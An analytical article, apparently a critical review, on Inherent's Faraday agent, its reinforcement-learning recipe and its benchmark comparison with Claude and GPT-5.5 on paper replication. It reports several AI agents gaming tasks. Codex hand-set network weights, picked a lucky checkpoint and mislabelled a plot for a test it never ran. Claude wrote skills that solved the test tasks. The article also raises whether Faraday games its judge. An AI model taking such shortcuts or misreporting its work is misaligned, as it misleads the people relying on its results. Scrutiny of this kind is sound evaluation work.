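Inherent already has material for testing this. For a separate experiment, it had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten of the papers to make a different claim, usually the reverse of the original. One concerns Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The real paper shows that leaving out a certain correction can make training unstable, and the rewritten one claims that the correction is unnecessary. Inherent used these papers to compare agents, but they could also be used to test the judge. An agent that runs the Adam experiment properly should find that the rewritten claim is false, and a good judge would give it full marks for reporting that.

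## How Faraday was trained

Faraday began as Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026 for anyone to download. Inherent had it attempt Replica's 242 machine-learning tasks repeatedly, and used the rubric judge's scores to adjust the model after every 80 attempts. The training did not change Codex, the coding agent that writes Faraday's programs, so what Faraday learned was limited to planning experiments, instructing Codex and checking what Codex returned.

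### A researcher that may not write code

Qwen's makers advertise the model for its coding, but the standing instructions for Faraday describe Faraday as "a researcher, not a coder" and require it to hand all programming to Codex. Faraday has five tools, which run commands, create or edit files, open files, list folders and search for text. It uses the command tool to run a script that calls Codex, and gets back a transcript of what Codex did and how long each step took. Only the instructions keep Faraday from coding, since it could also write a program with the file-editing tool.

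Codex can't see the task or Faraday's notes, so Faraday has to pass on everything that matters, including the time left and the processor available. In the ReLU task, a request to "train both networks" with no deadline could start a two-hour run when only 25 minutes remain. The instructions recommend many small requests, each with one clear result, because a mistake in a large request wastes more of the hour. Faraday can draft the write-up while Codex works in the background, and can run several copies of Codex at once.

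Faraday's running record can hold 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and the software never shortens or summarises the earlier parts. Late in training, an average attempt took about 50 turns, each consisting of one reply from the model and any tool calls in it. That leaves about 2,600 tokens for each turn and its results, so Faraday can't read many long logs in full.

Other AI scientists often have more elaborate software around the model. Some divide the work among agents with fixed roles, such as proposing ideas, writing code and reviewing results. Falck and colleagues call these designs "somewhat brittle and reductive", because each agent can only do what its role allows. Evolutionary systems like AlphaEvolve follow a built-in search cycle. Faraday has no fixed roles or search cycle, and decides for itself whether to tune an experiment, start again or stop. It sees no score while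 it works.

The argument for this is that a designer's rules stay fixed, while training can keep improving a model's own habits. But a team of agents can use a new model the day it comes out, without training, and fixed roles make it easier to see which part went wrong. Inherent hasn't reported running either kind of system on Replica, so its preference rests on reasoning rather than a direct comparison. The setup is also simple partly because OpenAI had already built a loop, tools and instructions into Codex.

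*ToolOrchestra* (2025) had already described a small model that learned, through reinforcement learning, to choose among tools and other models, including larger ones. On one test of tool use, the small model called the much larger GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and still beat an agent that used GPT-5 for every step. Faraday extends this approach to a tool that can work alone for many minutes and make its own decisions.

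### Comparing eight attempts

Inherent's training method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a model mathematics. The previous standard method trained a second network to predict how well an attempt would go, and rewarded the model for beating the prediction. GRPO removes the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same question.

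The ten tasks in each of Faraday's training steps come from papers spread evenly across the years 1990–2026, and the model makes eight attempts at each. Every attempt gets an advantage, *A*, which is positive if training should make its tokens more likely and negative if it should make them less likely. The original version of GRPO calculates it from the attempt's reward *r* as

*A* = (*r* − average of the whole group) / standard deviation of the group

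Faraday's version leaves the attempt itself out of the average:

*A* = *r* − average of the other seven

If one attempt scores 0.82 and the other seven average 0.68, its advantage is 0.14.

Kool and colleagues proposed this approach in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to training language models on human preferences. It makes the comparison unbiased, because an attempt's own luck no longer affects the average it is compared with. But the effect is small. If an attempt's reward is *r* and the average of all eight rewards is *m*, the other seven average (8*m* − *r*)/7, and subtracting that from *r* gives 8/7 × (*r* − *m*). Leaving the attempt out therefore makes every advantage in the group 14% larger and changes nothing else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also calls the difference "modest".

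Whether to divide by the standard deviation matters more when a judge supplies the rewards. If four attempts at one task score 0.70 and four score 0.72, while at another task four score 0.3 and four score 0.9, dividing gives advantages of −1 and +1 for both tasks. Without the division, the advantages are about ±0.01 for the first task and ±0.34 for the second. Leaving it out is much more sensible here, because Falck and colleagues treat gaps of up to 0.02, like the one in the first task, as possible judge noise. They don't say whether they kept the division, but the leave-one-out method they cite doesn't include it, so they probably dropped it.

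Inherent also changed how much each token counts. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt and then over the attempts. If one attempt has 20,000 tokens and another 80,000, each token in the longer one counts a quarter as much. Faraday's training averages over all the tokens together, so they count equally. The idea comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its developers found that the original averaging penalised long attempts full of gibberish too little. The change added only one point to their model's score on a mathematics competition, but it made training steadier.

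### Keeping the changes small

Attempts finish at different times, and the processors that do the training would sit idle if they waited for the slowest. Inherent therefore lets training continue while new attempts are under way. The model may change three to six times between the start of an attempt and its use in training. Training on an older version's attempts can make the current model worse, so the method limits how much any one attempt can change it.

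The limit works on the ratio ρ, which is the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. For each token, training tries to raise

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.85, 1.35) × *A*)

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.85 with 0.85 and any above 1.35 with 1.35. Take a token that had a probability of 0.20. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability helps the score until it reaches 0.27, and going further earns nothing. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.17.

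Many systems use limits of 0.8 and 1.2, which are equally far from 1. *DAPO* found that these let a likely token become almost certain, while a token with a probability of 0.01 could only rise to 0.012 in one round. The model's attempts soon became nearly identical, which is a serious problem for a method that learns from the differences between them. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit to 1.28. Faraday's upper limit of 1.35 would let the same rare token reach 0.0135, and its lower limit of 0.85 makes unlikely tokens disappear more slowly.

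Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping rarely mattered in their experiments, where it affected less than 5% of the training signal. But they were training models to give short answers that people prefer, and the models learned from each answer soon after writing it. Faraday learns from older attempts, so clipping takes effect more often.

The method also includes a small penalty for drifting away from the original Qwen model. In *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for each token is a constant times

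*D* = *q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1

where *p* is the probability under the model in training and *q* is the probability under the model it started from. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, *D* is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. Faraday's constant is 0.003, so the penalty is about 0.0006, tiny next to an advantage of 0.14. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and *DAPO* dropped the penalty altogether. The gap between 0.003 and 0.04 may be less than it looks, because advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation are often about ten times smaller too.

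Another safeguard handles mismatches between two programs. One runs the model to produce attempts, and the other recalculates the probability of each token for training. The two probabilities should agree, but rounding and the delay between the programs cause differences. Training uses only tokens for which the ratio between the two is from 0.3 to 4. If one program gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.1, they differ by a factor of five, so training ignores that token.

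Training also leaves Qwen's 27 billion original parameters unchanged. Inherent used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds two thin grids of new numbers beside each large grid in the model and trains only the new numbers. A grid of 5,000 by 5,000 holds 25 million numbers. At the size Inherent chose, the additions would be 5,000 by 128 and 128 by 5,000, or 1.28 million numbers in total, about 5% as many. Multiplying the two thin grids together gives a full-size correction, which the model adds to the original grid. This makes training much cheaper but limits the kinds of change it can make.

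### Which turns deserve the credit

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which works well enough for a short answer but badly for an hour's work. A strong attempt at the ReLU task might include one turn in which the agent decides to tune both networks and ten in which it fiddles with the colours of the plot, and training would encourage all eleven equally. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes the reverse, where one wrong tool call near the start earns the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. *TRACE* (2026) adds the more general point that a final score can rank attempts but can't separate useful tool calls from harmful ones within an attempt.

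For the last quarter of training, Inherent had the judge give a weight to every turn as well as a score to the whole attempt. The software then rescales the weights. If turn *k* has *n*ₖ tokens and the judge gives it a weight of *u*ₖ, the final weight is

*w*ₖ = *u*ₖ × (total tokens) / (*u*₁*n*₁ + *u*₂*n*₂ + …)

Suppose an attempt has an advantage of 0.14 and three turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens, which the judge weights 3, 2 and 0.5. Each turn's weight times its tokens adds up to 300 + 600 + 300 = 1,200. The attempt has only 1,000 tokens, so every weight is multiplied by 1,000/1,200.

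| Turn | Tokens | Judge's weight | Final weight | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Without the weights, every token would get 0.14, the first turn's share of the total would rise from 10% to 25%, and the third's would fall from 60% to 25%. The total over the 1,000 tokens is 140 either way, so a judge that gives high weights can't make one attempt count for more than another. Inherent rescales the weights from each of the judge's three verdicts and then averages them, which leaves the total the same.

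With *w* for the weight of the token's turn, training now raises the average, over all tokens, of

min(ρ*wA*, clip(ρ, 0.85, 1.35) × *wA*) − 0.003*D*

Falck and colleagues found that, across 577,585 turns, the judge gave more weight to the early and middle parts of an attempt and to turns that hand work to Codex. They take this as a sign that it identifies the important decisions. But a judge could also produce this pattern by always giving planning more weight than tidying up, without identifying which plan helped.

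The weights can make a turn count for more or less, but they can't change encouragement into discouragement. If a good attempt contains a bad mistake, the judge can at best give that turn a weight near zero. In a poor attempt, a higher weight makes training discourage a turn more. With an advantage of −0.14, the first turn in the table would get −0.35 per token, so training would discourage it most. That is right if the first turn caused the failure, but wrong if the judge gave it a high weight because it was the one good decision in the attempt. Falck and colleagues describe the weights as credit, which leaves it unclear how the judge should weight turns in a failed attempt.

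Zhang argues that credit from a judge is only a stand-in for a turn's real effect unless someone checks it by experiment. This would mean restoring the agent's workspace to the moment before the turn, having the agent do something else, letting it finish, and comparing the scores. For an attempt with 50 turns and an average of half an hour left after each, replaying every turn once would take 25 hours. That is too slow for training, but Inherent could test a few dozen turns to see whether the judge's weights predict the results.

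Other researchers have tried ways of assigning credit that take less compute. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each step by how unlikely the model's response was, compared with the average for that attempt. The scores average one, much like Faraday's weights, and don't require a judge, but a surprising step isn't always important. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step of a search agent by how much it increases a teacher model's confidence in the correct answer. This needs a correct answer, which a replication doesn't have. According to Falck and colleagues, the *TIPS* team also tried weights from an AI judge, using a different formula, and got negative results. Inherent's success with a similar idea is therefore interesting, but not settled.

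### Five stages and 52,720 attempts

Inherent changed the recipe several times during training, for reasons of cost and stability, and to move from shorter tasks to longer ones.

| Steps | Attempts | Rounds per task | New in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 8,000 | 4.1 | Codex runs on GPT-5.4 mini; 30 minutes per attempt; one verdict from the judge; equal credit for every turn |
| 101–382 | 22,560 | 11.7 | More precise arithmetic when producing attempts; learning rate doubled |
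| 383–489 | 8,560 | 4.4 | Codex runs on GPT-5.5; 60 minutes per attempt |
| 491–635 | 11,600 | 6.0 | Three verdicts from the judge; separate credit for each turn |
| 636–659 | 1,920 | 1.0 | Corrected captions |

The published list skips step 490, but the total of 52,720 attempts includes it. Each step covers ten tasks, so the model worked on each of the 242 training tasks about 27 times and made about 218 attempts at each. Because the model had so much practice on the same figures, a high score on them is weaker evidence of general skill than a high score on the 68 held-out tasks.

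The first 382 steps, 58% of the total, used the cheaper coding model and half-hour attempts. The attempts therefore took at most about 37,400 hours in total. The judge gave one verdict per attempt before step 491 and three per attempt from then on, or about 80,000 verdicts in all.

The two programs initially stored numbers differently. The one that produced attempts used 8 bits, which is faster but rounds numbers more roughly than the 16 bits used by the training program. At step 101, Inherent switched it to 16 bits as well and found this more stable.

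The stages changed several things at once, so the changes that helped can't be identified from Faraday's progress alone. From step 383, for example, the agent had a much better programmer to call on and twice as long to work, so its scores could have risen even if the model itself had learned nothing new. Separating the causes requires runs that differ in only one respect, and Falck and colleagues report two experiments that attempt this.

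### Two runs that collapsed

In one experiment, Falck and colleagues started from a late version of Faraday and continued training with equal credit for every turn. The rewards collapsed after about 50 steps, whereas they kept rising with separate credit. Around the time of the collapse, the model's choice of words became much more random, then much less varied. The gap between the probabilities in the two programs had already begun to widen, and eventually grew about a hundredfold. The researchers often saw the gap widen before a collapse, so it could serve as an early warning.

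The result suggests that separate credit helped, but it is a single comparison from one starting point. Long training runs can fail for many reasons, and repeating both versions a few times would show whether equal credit reliably causes the failure. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Faraday completed its first 489 steps with equal credit, including 107 steps with hour-long attempts. Perhaps equal credit only causes problems once a model has trained for a long time.

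The experiment also can't show that the judge chose the right turns. Inherent could test this by shuffling the weights among each attempt's turns and rescaling them. If training stayed just as stable, the benefit would come from uneven weights in general, not from the judge's understanding of the work. The three verdicts per attempt also need their own test. Inherent introduced them at the same step as separate credit, and the evidence for them comes from measurements of the judge's noise, not from a training run without them.

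In the other experiment, Inherent removed Codex and trained the original Qwen model to write its own code, using the settings from the end of Faraday's training. This version, called Faraday Coder, had lower rewards than Faraday at the same number of steps, even though it had an hour for each attempt and Faraday had only half an hour at that point. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

The lower rewards are good evidence that Codex is useful, as expected of a second model that specialises in programming. Falck and colleagues also suggest that a model that does its own coding can't improve as far. A single run that broke down can't establish that, because nobody knows how far the model would have improved with settings that kept it stable. Inherent had worked out stable settings for a model that delegates its coding, and one that writes its own programs may need different ones.

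The collapse also complicates the case for separate credit. If Faraday Coder used all the settings from the end of Faraday's training, it had separate credit and three verdicts per attempt from the start and still collapsed. These measures may make a collapse less likely, but they evidently don't prevent one.

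## How Faraday compared with Claude and GPT-5.5, and what the numbers show

After training Faraday, Inherent compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 310 Replica tasks. Claude ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Both, along with the copy of Codex that Faraday used as a tool, ran at the "extra high" setting, which makes a model reason longer before it acts. Every agent got the same task instructions, the same processor and one hour. Each attempted every task eight times, and Inherent averaged the rubric judge's scores.

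By this measure, Faraday beat both rivals on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks and on 60% (about 41) of the 68 held-out tasks. The second figure is fairer because Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks and its rivals hadn't. If all three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the held-out tasks, or about 23.

Faraday's average score on the held-out tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. These are modest leads on a scale from 0 to 1. If Claude averaged 0.60, for example, Faraday would average about 0.64 with a relative lead of 6%, or 0.66 with a lead of six percentage points. Faraday's whole spread of scores was higher than its rivals', so the lead didn't come from a few large wins.

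Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though the tasks aren't independent. Replica takes about three figures from each paper, so the 68 held-out tasks come from about 22 papers. An agent that understands a paper's method will probably do well on all of its figures. In the worst case, where one agent wins every task from a given paper, Faraday's result is equivalent to winning 13 of 22 papers. An agent no better than its two rivals would do that well only about 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't rule out a judge that favours Faraday for the wrong reasons.

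Faraday also led in every subject. In their blog post, Falck and colleagues name meta-learning, structural biology and materials science as its best. They also say it "struggles less with recent research", and present this as a sign that its skills carry over to work the original Qwen model had never seen. However, their chart of scores by publication year covers only papers in the training set. Even if Qwen hadn't seen the recent ones, Faraday had practised on them, so the chart can't show whether its scores on them come from general skill or from practice.

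### What the training added

The most convincing result comes from a control in which Inherent ran the original Qwen model with Faraday's tools and standing instructions but without the training. It came last, below GPT-5.5 working alone and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. So giving GPT-5.5 a supervisor doesn't help in itself, and a poor supervisor seems to make it do worse. The same small model raised the score after it was trained to supervise.

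Inherent also tried to improve Codex by changing only its instructions. In each of 24 rounds, Codex made eight attempts at ten training tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 then read all the attempts so far, along with the judge's comments, and rewrote the instructions. The final version includes warnings against faults such as misreading the paper's settings or building the expected answer into the program, and a complaint that agents hand in their work with more than 40 minutes left. Codex did not do meaningfully better with these instructions than with the original ones.

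Falck and colleagues infer that prompting can't achieve what training did, but one experiment is weak evidence for this. The 24 rounds involved 1,920 attempts, while Faraday learned from 52,720. The final instructions also mistakenly start by telling Codex to open the reference figure, the one thing Replica hides from it. A person who understood the tasks might write better instructions.

The complaint about unused time suggests a simpler explanation for part of Faraday's lead. Each agent had an hour but could stop early, and Faraday may have kept working for longer. If that is mainly what it has learned to do, a short program that sends Codex back to its task whenever it stops early might close much of the gap. Persistence would still be useful for Faraday to have learned, but it is much less than research taste.

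### Where Faraday did better

The judge gave five separate scores. On the training tasks, Faraday scored higher than both Claude and GPT-5.5 for matching the look of the plot, supporting the paper's claim and putting in effort. It only roughly matched Claude for following the paper's method and avoiding cheating.

This only partly supports Inherent's description of Faraday as "a more rigorous scientist". Repeating experiments and running all the conditions is part of rigour, and Faraday does better there. But the judge found it no more faithful or honest than Claude on average. The description fits some individual attempts much better, and Falck and colleagues give examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest.

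One comes from the 2002 paper on networks that learn precise timing. These are LSTMs, which have an internal memory and "gates" that control what enters and leaves it. The missing figure shows trained networks producing a signal that switches between high and low at regular intervals. Neither Faraday nor its rival Codex could train the networks successfully at first. The copy of Codex working for Faraday then tried to set the network's connections by hand, which would have produced the signal without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked.

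Codex, working alone, pushed its network towards the right answer through the network's starting values and extra training signals. It then picked a saved version that happened to show the desired result. GPT-5.5 wrote the code for both Codex and Faraday and tried a shortcut each time, but Faraday caught it and flagged it as a problem.

The other example is from GNoME, a DeepMind project that uses AI to discover new materials. Its figure shows that models get better at predicting the forces between atoms in unfamiliar materials when they train on more data. Faraday ran the experiment five times for each amount of data and plotted the spread of results. In its best attempt, Codex ran it once for each amount, so a reader couldn't tell a real improvement from a lucky run.

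The GNoME figure also tests whether a model trained on atoms at a low temperature still works at a high one, where atoms move more. Only Faraday ran this test. Codex labelled its plot as if it had, but the program that generated its data had no temperature setting, so the two sets of data that were supposed to differ came from the same source.

Claude took shortcuts too. One task concerns Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills while playing the video game *Minecraft* and then uses them on new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the library itself and included skills that solved the test tasks. Faraday had its agent learn the skills first, which was the point of the experiment.

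These are real differences in scientific practice, and someone with the code can verify them without trusting the judge's score. But they are the most favourable cases among 310 tasks. Inherent gives no examples where Claude or Codex did the proper experiment and Faraday took shortcuts, although Faraday lost to at least one rival on 40% of the held-out tasks.

Inherent also looked for moments of insight within individual attempts. It picked nine held-out tasks at random, took the best of Faraday's eight attempts at each, and had the judge score every version of the plot afterwards. Claude Opus 5 then described what had changed each time the score reached a new high. Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday "learns to value discoveries intrinsically", because it kept improving its work without seeing a score.

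The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. A line showing the best score so far can never fall, whichever agent does the work, and choosing the best of eight attempts makes a rise more likely. Claude and Codex might produce similar lines. Faraday was also rewarded for better replications throughout its training, so we would expect it to try to improve them. The charts do show that it revises its work productively, which matters for an agent that has to work alone for an hour.

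### What the human experts preferred

Inherent asked eleven experts to compare Faraday with Claude and Codex. In each comparison, an expert ranked three attempts at the same task, one from each agent, without knowing which agent had made which. The tasks included 18 from the training set and 11 held-out ones. Faraday came first in 29 of the 41 rankings, or 71%, compared with the third expected by chance. The experts ranked it above Claude 80% of the time and above Codex 88% of the time.

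However, Inherent used only sets of attempts in which the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals, so the study tested only whether experts agree with the judge when it scores Faraday as the clear winner. They usually did, which is better support for the judge than the earlier study of its rankings, where agreement was weak. But the experts preferred a rival in 12 of the 41 cases.

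The design can't show which agent people prefer on average. In an invented example with 100 sets of attempts, the judge sees a clear win for Faraday in 20.

| Judge's scores | Sets | Experts rank Faraday first |
|---|---|---|
| Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Anything else | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All sets | 100 | 30 (30%) |

Here the experts agree with the judge in 70% of the clear wins, about as often as in the real study, but Faraday comes first less often than it would by chance. If the experts ranked it first in half of the other 80 sets, it would come first in 54% of all sets. The study included only the top row, so its result is consistent with either case.

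Clear wins for Faraday may also be easy to find, even if the agents are about equal on average. Eight attempts by each of three agents make 512 possible sets for a single task, and some will combine one of Faraday's best attempts with poor ones by Claude and Codex. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't support a claim about average preference, which they say would need a larger study with randomly chosen tasks. A simpler first step would be to show experts the sets where the judge put Claude or Codex 0.2 ahead and see whether they agree with the judge as often.

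For each of four papers in Replica, Inherent also got comments from the original researchers on Faraday's attempt at one of their figures. The papers cover machine-learning predictions of molecular energies, the design of new molecules, DeepMind's general-purpose agent Gato, and Sakana's AI Scientist.

Their comments were mixed. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", and another said Faraday's program followed an equation in the paper more closely, apparently in comparison with some other version. The complaints were about a problem that was "probably too easy", a "particularly bad" paragraph in the write-up, and needlessly convoluted code. Choosing too easy a problem is a serious fault, because scaling an experiment down without losing its point is the main skill that Replica is supposed to teach. Four sets of comments are too few to show how common the fault is, and they cover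 only Faraday's work, so they don't help to rank it against Claude's.

### Imagined papers and full-size experiments

To test whether Faraday could do more than replicate real papers, Inherent chose ten papers at random, five from each part of Replica, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write two altered versions of each. One version kept the paper's claim but applied it to different data. For example, a claim about handwritten digits became one about pictures of clothing. The other version changed the claim, usually reversing it, as with the altered Adam paper. Claude rewrote the paper, the caption and the hidden figure to match.

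The judge scored Faraday above Codex on 19 of these 20 tasks, again over eight attempts each. This is useful evidence against the worry that Faraday scores well by remembering published figures, since that helps little when the target has changed. Falck and colleagues also suggest that "in a weak sense" Faraday innovates better than Codex, though they warn that nobody has compared the judge's scores with people's on imagined papers.

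"Innovates" overstates what Faraday did here, because Claude chose the question, the setting and the expected answer, and Faraday only had to design the experiment. Checking a known claim on new data is a routine and valuable part of research, but it doesn't test whether an agent can come up with an idea.

The reversed claims raise a more serious problem. One of the original papers shows that a neural network that has learned the laws of physics can jump a simulation forward in one huge step and still get nearly the right answer. In Claude's version, the step fails and blurs what should be a sharp shock wave. An honest test would probably show that the step works, but a less scrupulous agent could easily make it fail by training the network badly.

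Faraday's high scores on the reversed papers could therefore mean that it reports unwelcome results well, or that it is good at producing whatever result the paper leads it to expect. Counting how many of its attempts supported the false claims would help distinguish these explanations and be more informative than the 19 wins.

Inherent also tested Faraday on larger experiments. It took one figure from each of eight papers outside the training set and gave each agent enough time and computing power to repeat the original experiment in full. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how much each task needed, up to a limit of eight hours and eight Nvidia B300 processors. Inherent also doubled the maximum length of Faraday's record to 256,000 tokens. Three of the papers appeared after the training data ended for all the models involved, so none could have learned about them in training.

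Faraday had a higher average score than Claude and won on five of the eight tasks, but each agent attempted each task only once. If the two were equally good, Faraday would win five or more of the eight about 36% of the time. Falck and colleagues say the result suggests that Faraday can generalise to larger experiments, but that a stronger claim would need more tasks and a check of the judge at this scale. The result doesn't show that Faraday is better than Claude at such work, but it does show that an agent that practised on one-hour tasks can still work competently when it has eight hours, which it might have failed to do.

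### How fair was the contest?

The biggest concern is that Faraday was trained to score well with the same kind of judge that later compared it with Claude and GPT-5.5, which had no such training. Falck and colleagues cite the held-out tasks as evidence that Faraday learned a general approach to replication, but those tasks cover different subjects with the same judge. If Faraday had learned that GPT-5.5 gives higher scores to a certain kind of write-up or an extra set of error bars, that would raise its scores on crystals as much as on neural networks.

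Two of Inherent's other results partly answer this. The human experts, who had no part in the training, mostly agreed with the judge about Faraday's clearest wins. Codex's instructions were repeatedly rewritten using the judge's comments, which gave it a good deal of advice on what the judge rewards, but it hardly improved. So Faraday's lead probably doesn't come only from knowing how the judge scores. How much of a 6% lead would remain under a different judge is still unknown. A model from another company could rescore all 1,632 of the three agents' attempts at the held-out tasks without anyone rerunning an experiment.

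The results also suggest that any preference the judge has for code by GPT-5.5, the model it runs on, is limited, because it still scored Claude above GPT-5.5. Such a preference can't easily explain Faraday's lead over Codex, since GPT-5.5 wrote the programs for both, but it could account for some of Faraday's smaller lead over Claude.

The comparison was between GPT-5.5 alone and GPT-5.5 directed by Faraday, a small, specially trained model. Inherent's post accurately emphasises how small Faraday is next to the model it directs, but Faraday's score depends partly on that model. An earlier version of Faraday, which had trained only with the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, scored higher on the held-out tasks when Inherent gave it GPT-5.5 instead.

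Falck and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since human scientists use coding agents too. Untrained Qwen's poor results also show that having two models isn't enough, but they don't show whether the supervisor needs special training or just needs to be a better model. Putting Claude or GPT-5.5 in Faraday's place, with the same instructions and its own copy of Codex to direct, would help answer that. If GPT-5.5 supervising GPT-5.5 did as well as Faraday, the benefit would come mostly from separating planning from coding, and Faraday would be a cheaper supervisor but not a uniquely skilled one.

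The systems also had equal time and hardware, but they may not have cost the same to run. Faraday can run several copies of Codex at once, and Inherent has to pay OpenAI for each. A scientist choosing between them would want to know the cost of a good replication as well as the score after an hour.

Neither rival was its maker's best model when Inherent published its results on 14 August. Two weeks earlier, Snorkel AI (2026) had updated Senior SWE-Bench, its test of coding agents. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 30.5% and GPT-5.5 at 29.5%. That test measures programming, so it doesn't show how the newer models would do on Replica. Inherent evidently had access to one of them, since it used Claude Opus 5 to label Faraday's insights. But running thousands of hour-long attempts takes time, and any comparison of this kind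 dates quickly. Faraday's advantage over Claude was measured only against an older model.

### The reception in August, and what outsiders could check

Hughes played down the contest in an interview with TechCrunch on 22 August. 凤凰网's *小模型赢了GPT-5.5！这家初创公司有点东西* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, quotes Hughes as saying that Inherent was pleased to beat the leading agents but was more interested in how it had built the system. Hughes also defended replication as a training task, saying that many PhD students start with it. The report's headline begins "A small model beat GPT-5.5!" but omits that Faraday itself used GPT-5.5.

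The technology site i-SCOOP quotes Hughes as wanting a teammate who comes back and says "I got curious about this", having already run some experiments. That goes well beyond anything Inherent tested, since each of Faraday's tasks specifies the figure to produce and leaves little room for curiosity.

According to the interview, Inherent had about twelve employees, all working from its King's Cross office, and planned to have 20 to 25 by the end of the year. Hughes, speaking personally, criticised "garden leave", the British practice of keeping departing staff from joining or starting a competitor for some months, which had affected Hughes's own move.

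Radical Ventures, an investor in Inherent, called this form of replication a "strong proxy for research judgment". That is Inherent's hypothesis, but the August experiments didn't test it, because none compared how well an agent replicates research with how well it does original research. i-SCOOP was more careful in places, pointing out that Inherent had designed and run the benchmark, that no independent institution had validated the results, and that the method might not work on messier data or for generating new hypotheses.

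Independent validation would have been difficult. On 22 August, the Hugging Face page for the paper by Falck and colleagues listed no accompanying model, dataset or demonstration. Inherent's announcement linked to the paper and to job advertisements, but not to the trained weights, tasks or code. The paper does print Faraday's instructions, the task instructions and three sample rubrics, and the original Qwen model is public. An outside team could use these to build something similar, but it would have to fill in the missing details itself, so a different result wouldn't necessarily mean Inherent was wrong.

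Inherent could let other researchers check its results without releasing its model. If it published the plots, code and write-ups from the held-out attempts, with the agents' names removed, researchers could rank a random sample and compare their rankings with the judge's. They could also check how often Faraday took the shortcuts that Inherent found in its rivals' work.

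## What other studies found about AI agents doing research, 2025–2026

Inherent's central bet is that as an agent gets better at replicating research, it will also get better at doing original research. Other researchers have tested agents on both kinds of work, but none trained an agent on replication and then gave it a new question, so their evidence is indirect. Their results show which parts of research are hard for agents, and one can ask whether replication gives practice at those parts.

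### What a replication score measures

Agents' replication scores range from under 20% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from what the agent is given and who grades the result. In easier tests, such as those in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, the agent gets the original code and data. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agents in that study did well on checks that files and scripts were present, but struggled to get the right result. That description fits Codex, which got about 63% of its tasks right, better than it fits Claude Code, which got over 93% right.

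*ReplicationBench*, from 2025, gives the agent the data and an astrophysics paper with the key numbers masked, but not the code. The agent has up to six hours. Most answers are numbers. The researchers who wrote the astrophysics paper set a tolerance for each, and the agent gets credit for a task only if every number falls within its tolerance. One task asks for the three masses at which black-hole mergers peak, each with an upper and a lower bound, which makes nine numbers. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would get all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested, with an average score of 19.3%.

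OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its best agent at launch scored 21.0%, but this isn't equivalent to a similar score on *ReplicationBench*, because *PaperBench* gives partial credit. As *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains, each paper's original authors helped to develop a rubric that divides the work into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. A language model marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average. Suppose writing the code has a weight of 2, and running it and matching the results have weights of 1 each. An agent that meets 60% of the coding requirements, 20% of the running ones and none of the matching ones scores (2 × 0.6 + 0.2)/4, or 35%. On *ReplicationBench* it would score zero. A cheaper version of *PaperBench* marks only the code, without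 running it.

In July 2026, a coding agent matched all 158 claims it set out to reproduce in twelve runs on four papers in scientific machine learning, which applies neural networks to problems such as physical simulation. The workflow gives the agent only the paper's materials and requires it to list the claims it will reproduce and attach evidence to each one before it finishes. The perfect score is good evidence that the agent worked in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that it replicated the papers accurately. The agent drew up the lists itself, and different runs divided the same paper differently and used different rules for accepting evidence. The numbers also came closer to the originals in some runs than in others.

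VERITAS, which Liu and colleagues published in the same month, covers 65 papers from computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics. According to Falck and colleagues, it extracts a paper's claims and checks each against evidence from the agent's own experiments. This method can in principle show that a claim is wrong, whereas under Replica's rubrics such a result mostly counts as a shortcoming of the replication.

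| Field | What the agent starts with | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | Authors' code and data | Correct answers about the findings | Claude Code over 93%, Codex about 63% |
| Astrophysics (*ReplicationBench*) | Masked paper and data | All numbers within a tolerance | Best model 19.3% in 2025 |
| Machine learning (*PaperBench*) | Paper | Weighted rubric developed with the authors | Best agent 21.0% in 2025 |
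| Scientific machine learning | Paper materials | Claims and rules chosen by the agent | 158 of 158 claims |
| Machine learning and AI for science (Replica) | Paper with one figure hidden | Rubric written by Claude | Faraday first on 60% of held-out tasks |

The 2025 scores come from models that are long out of date, so they don't measure the limit of what agents can do today.

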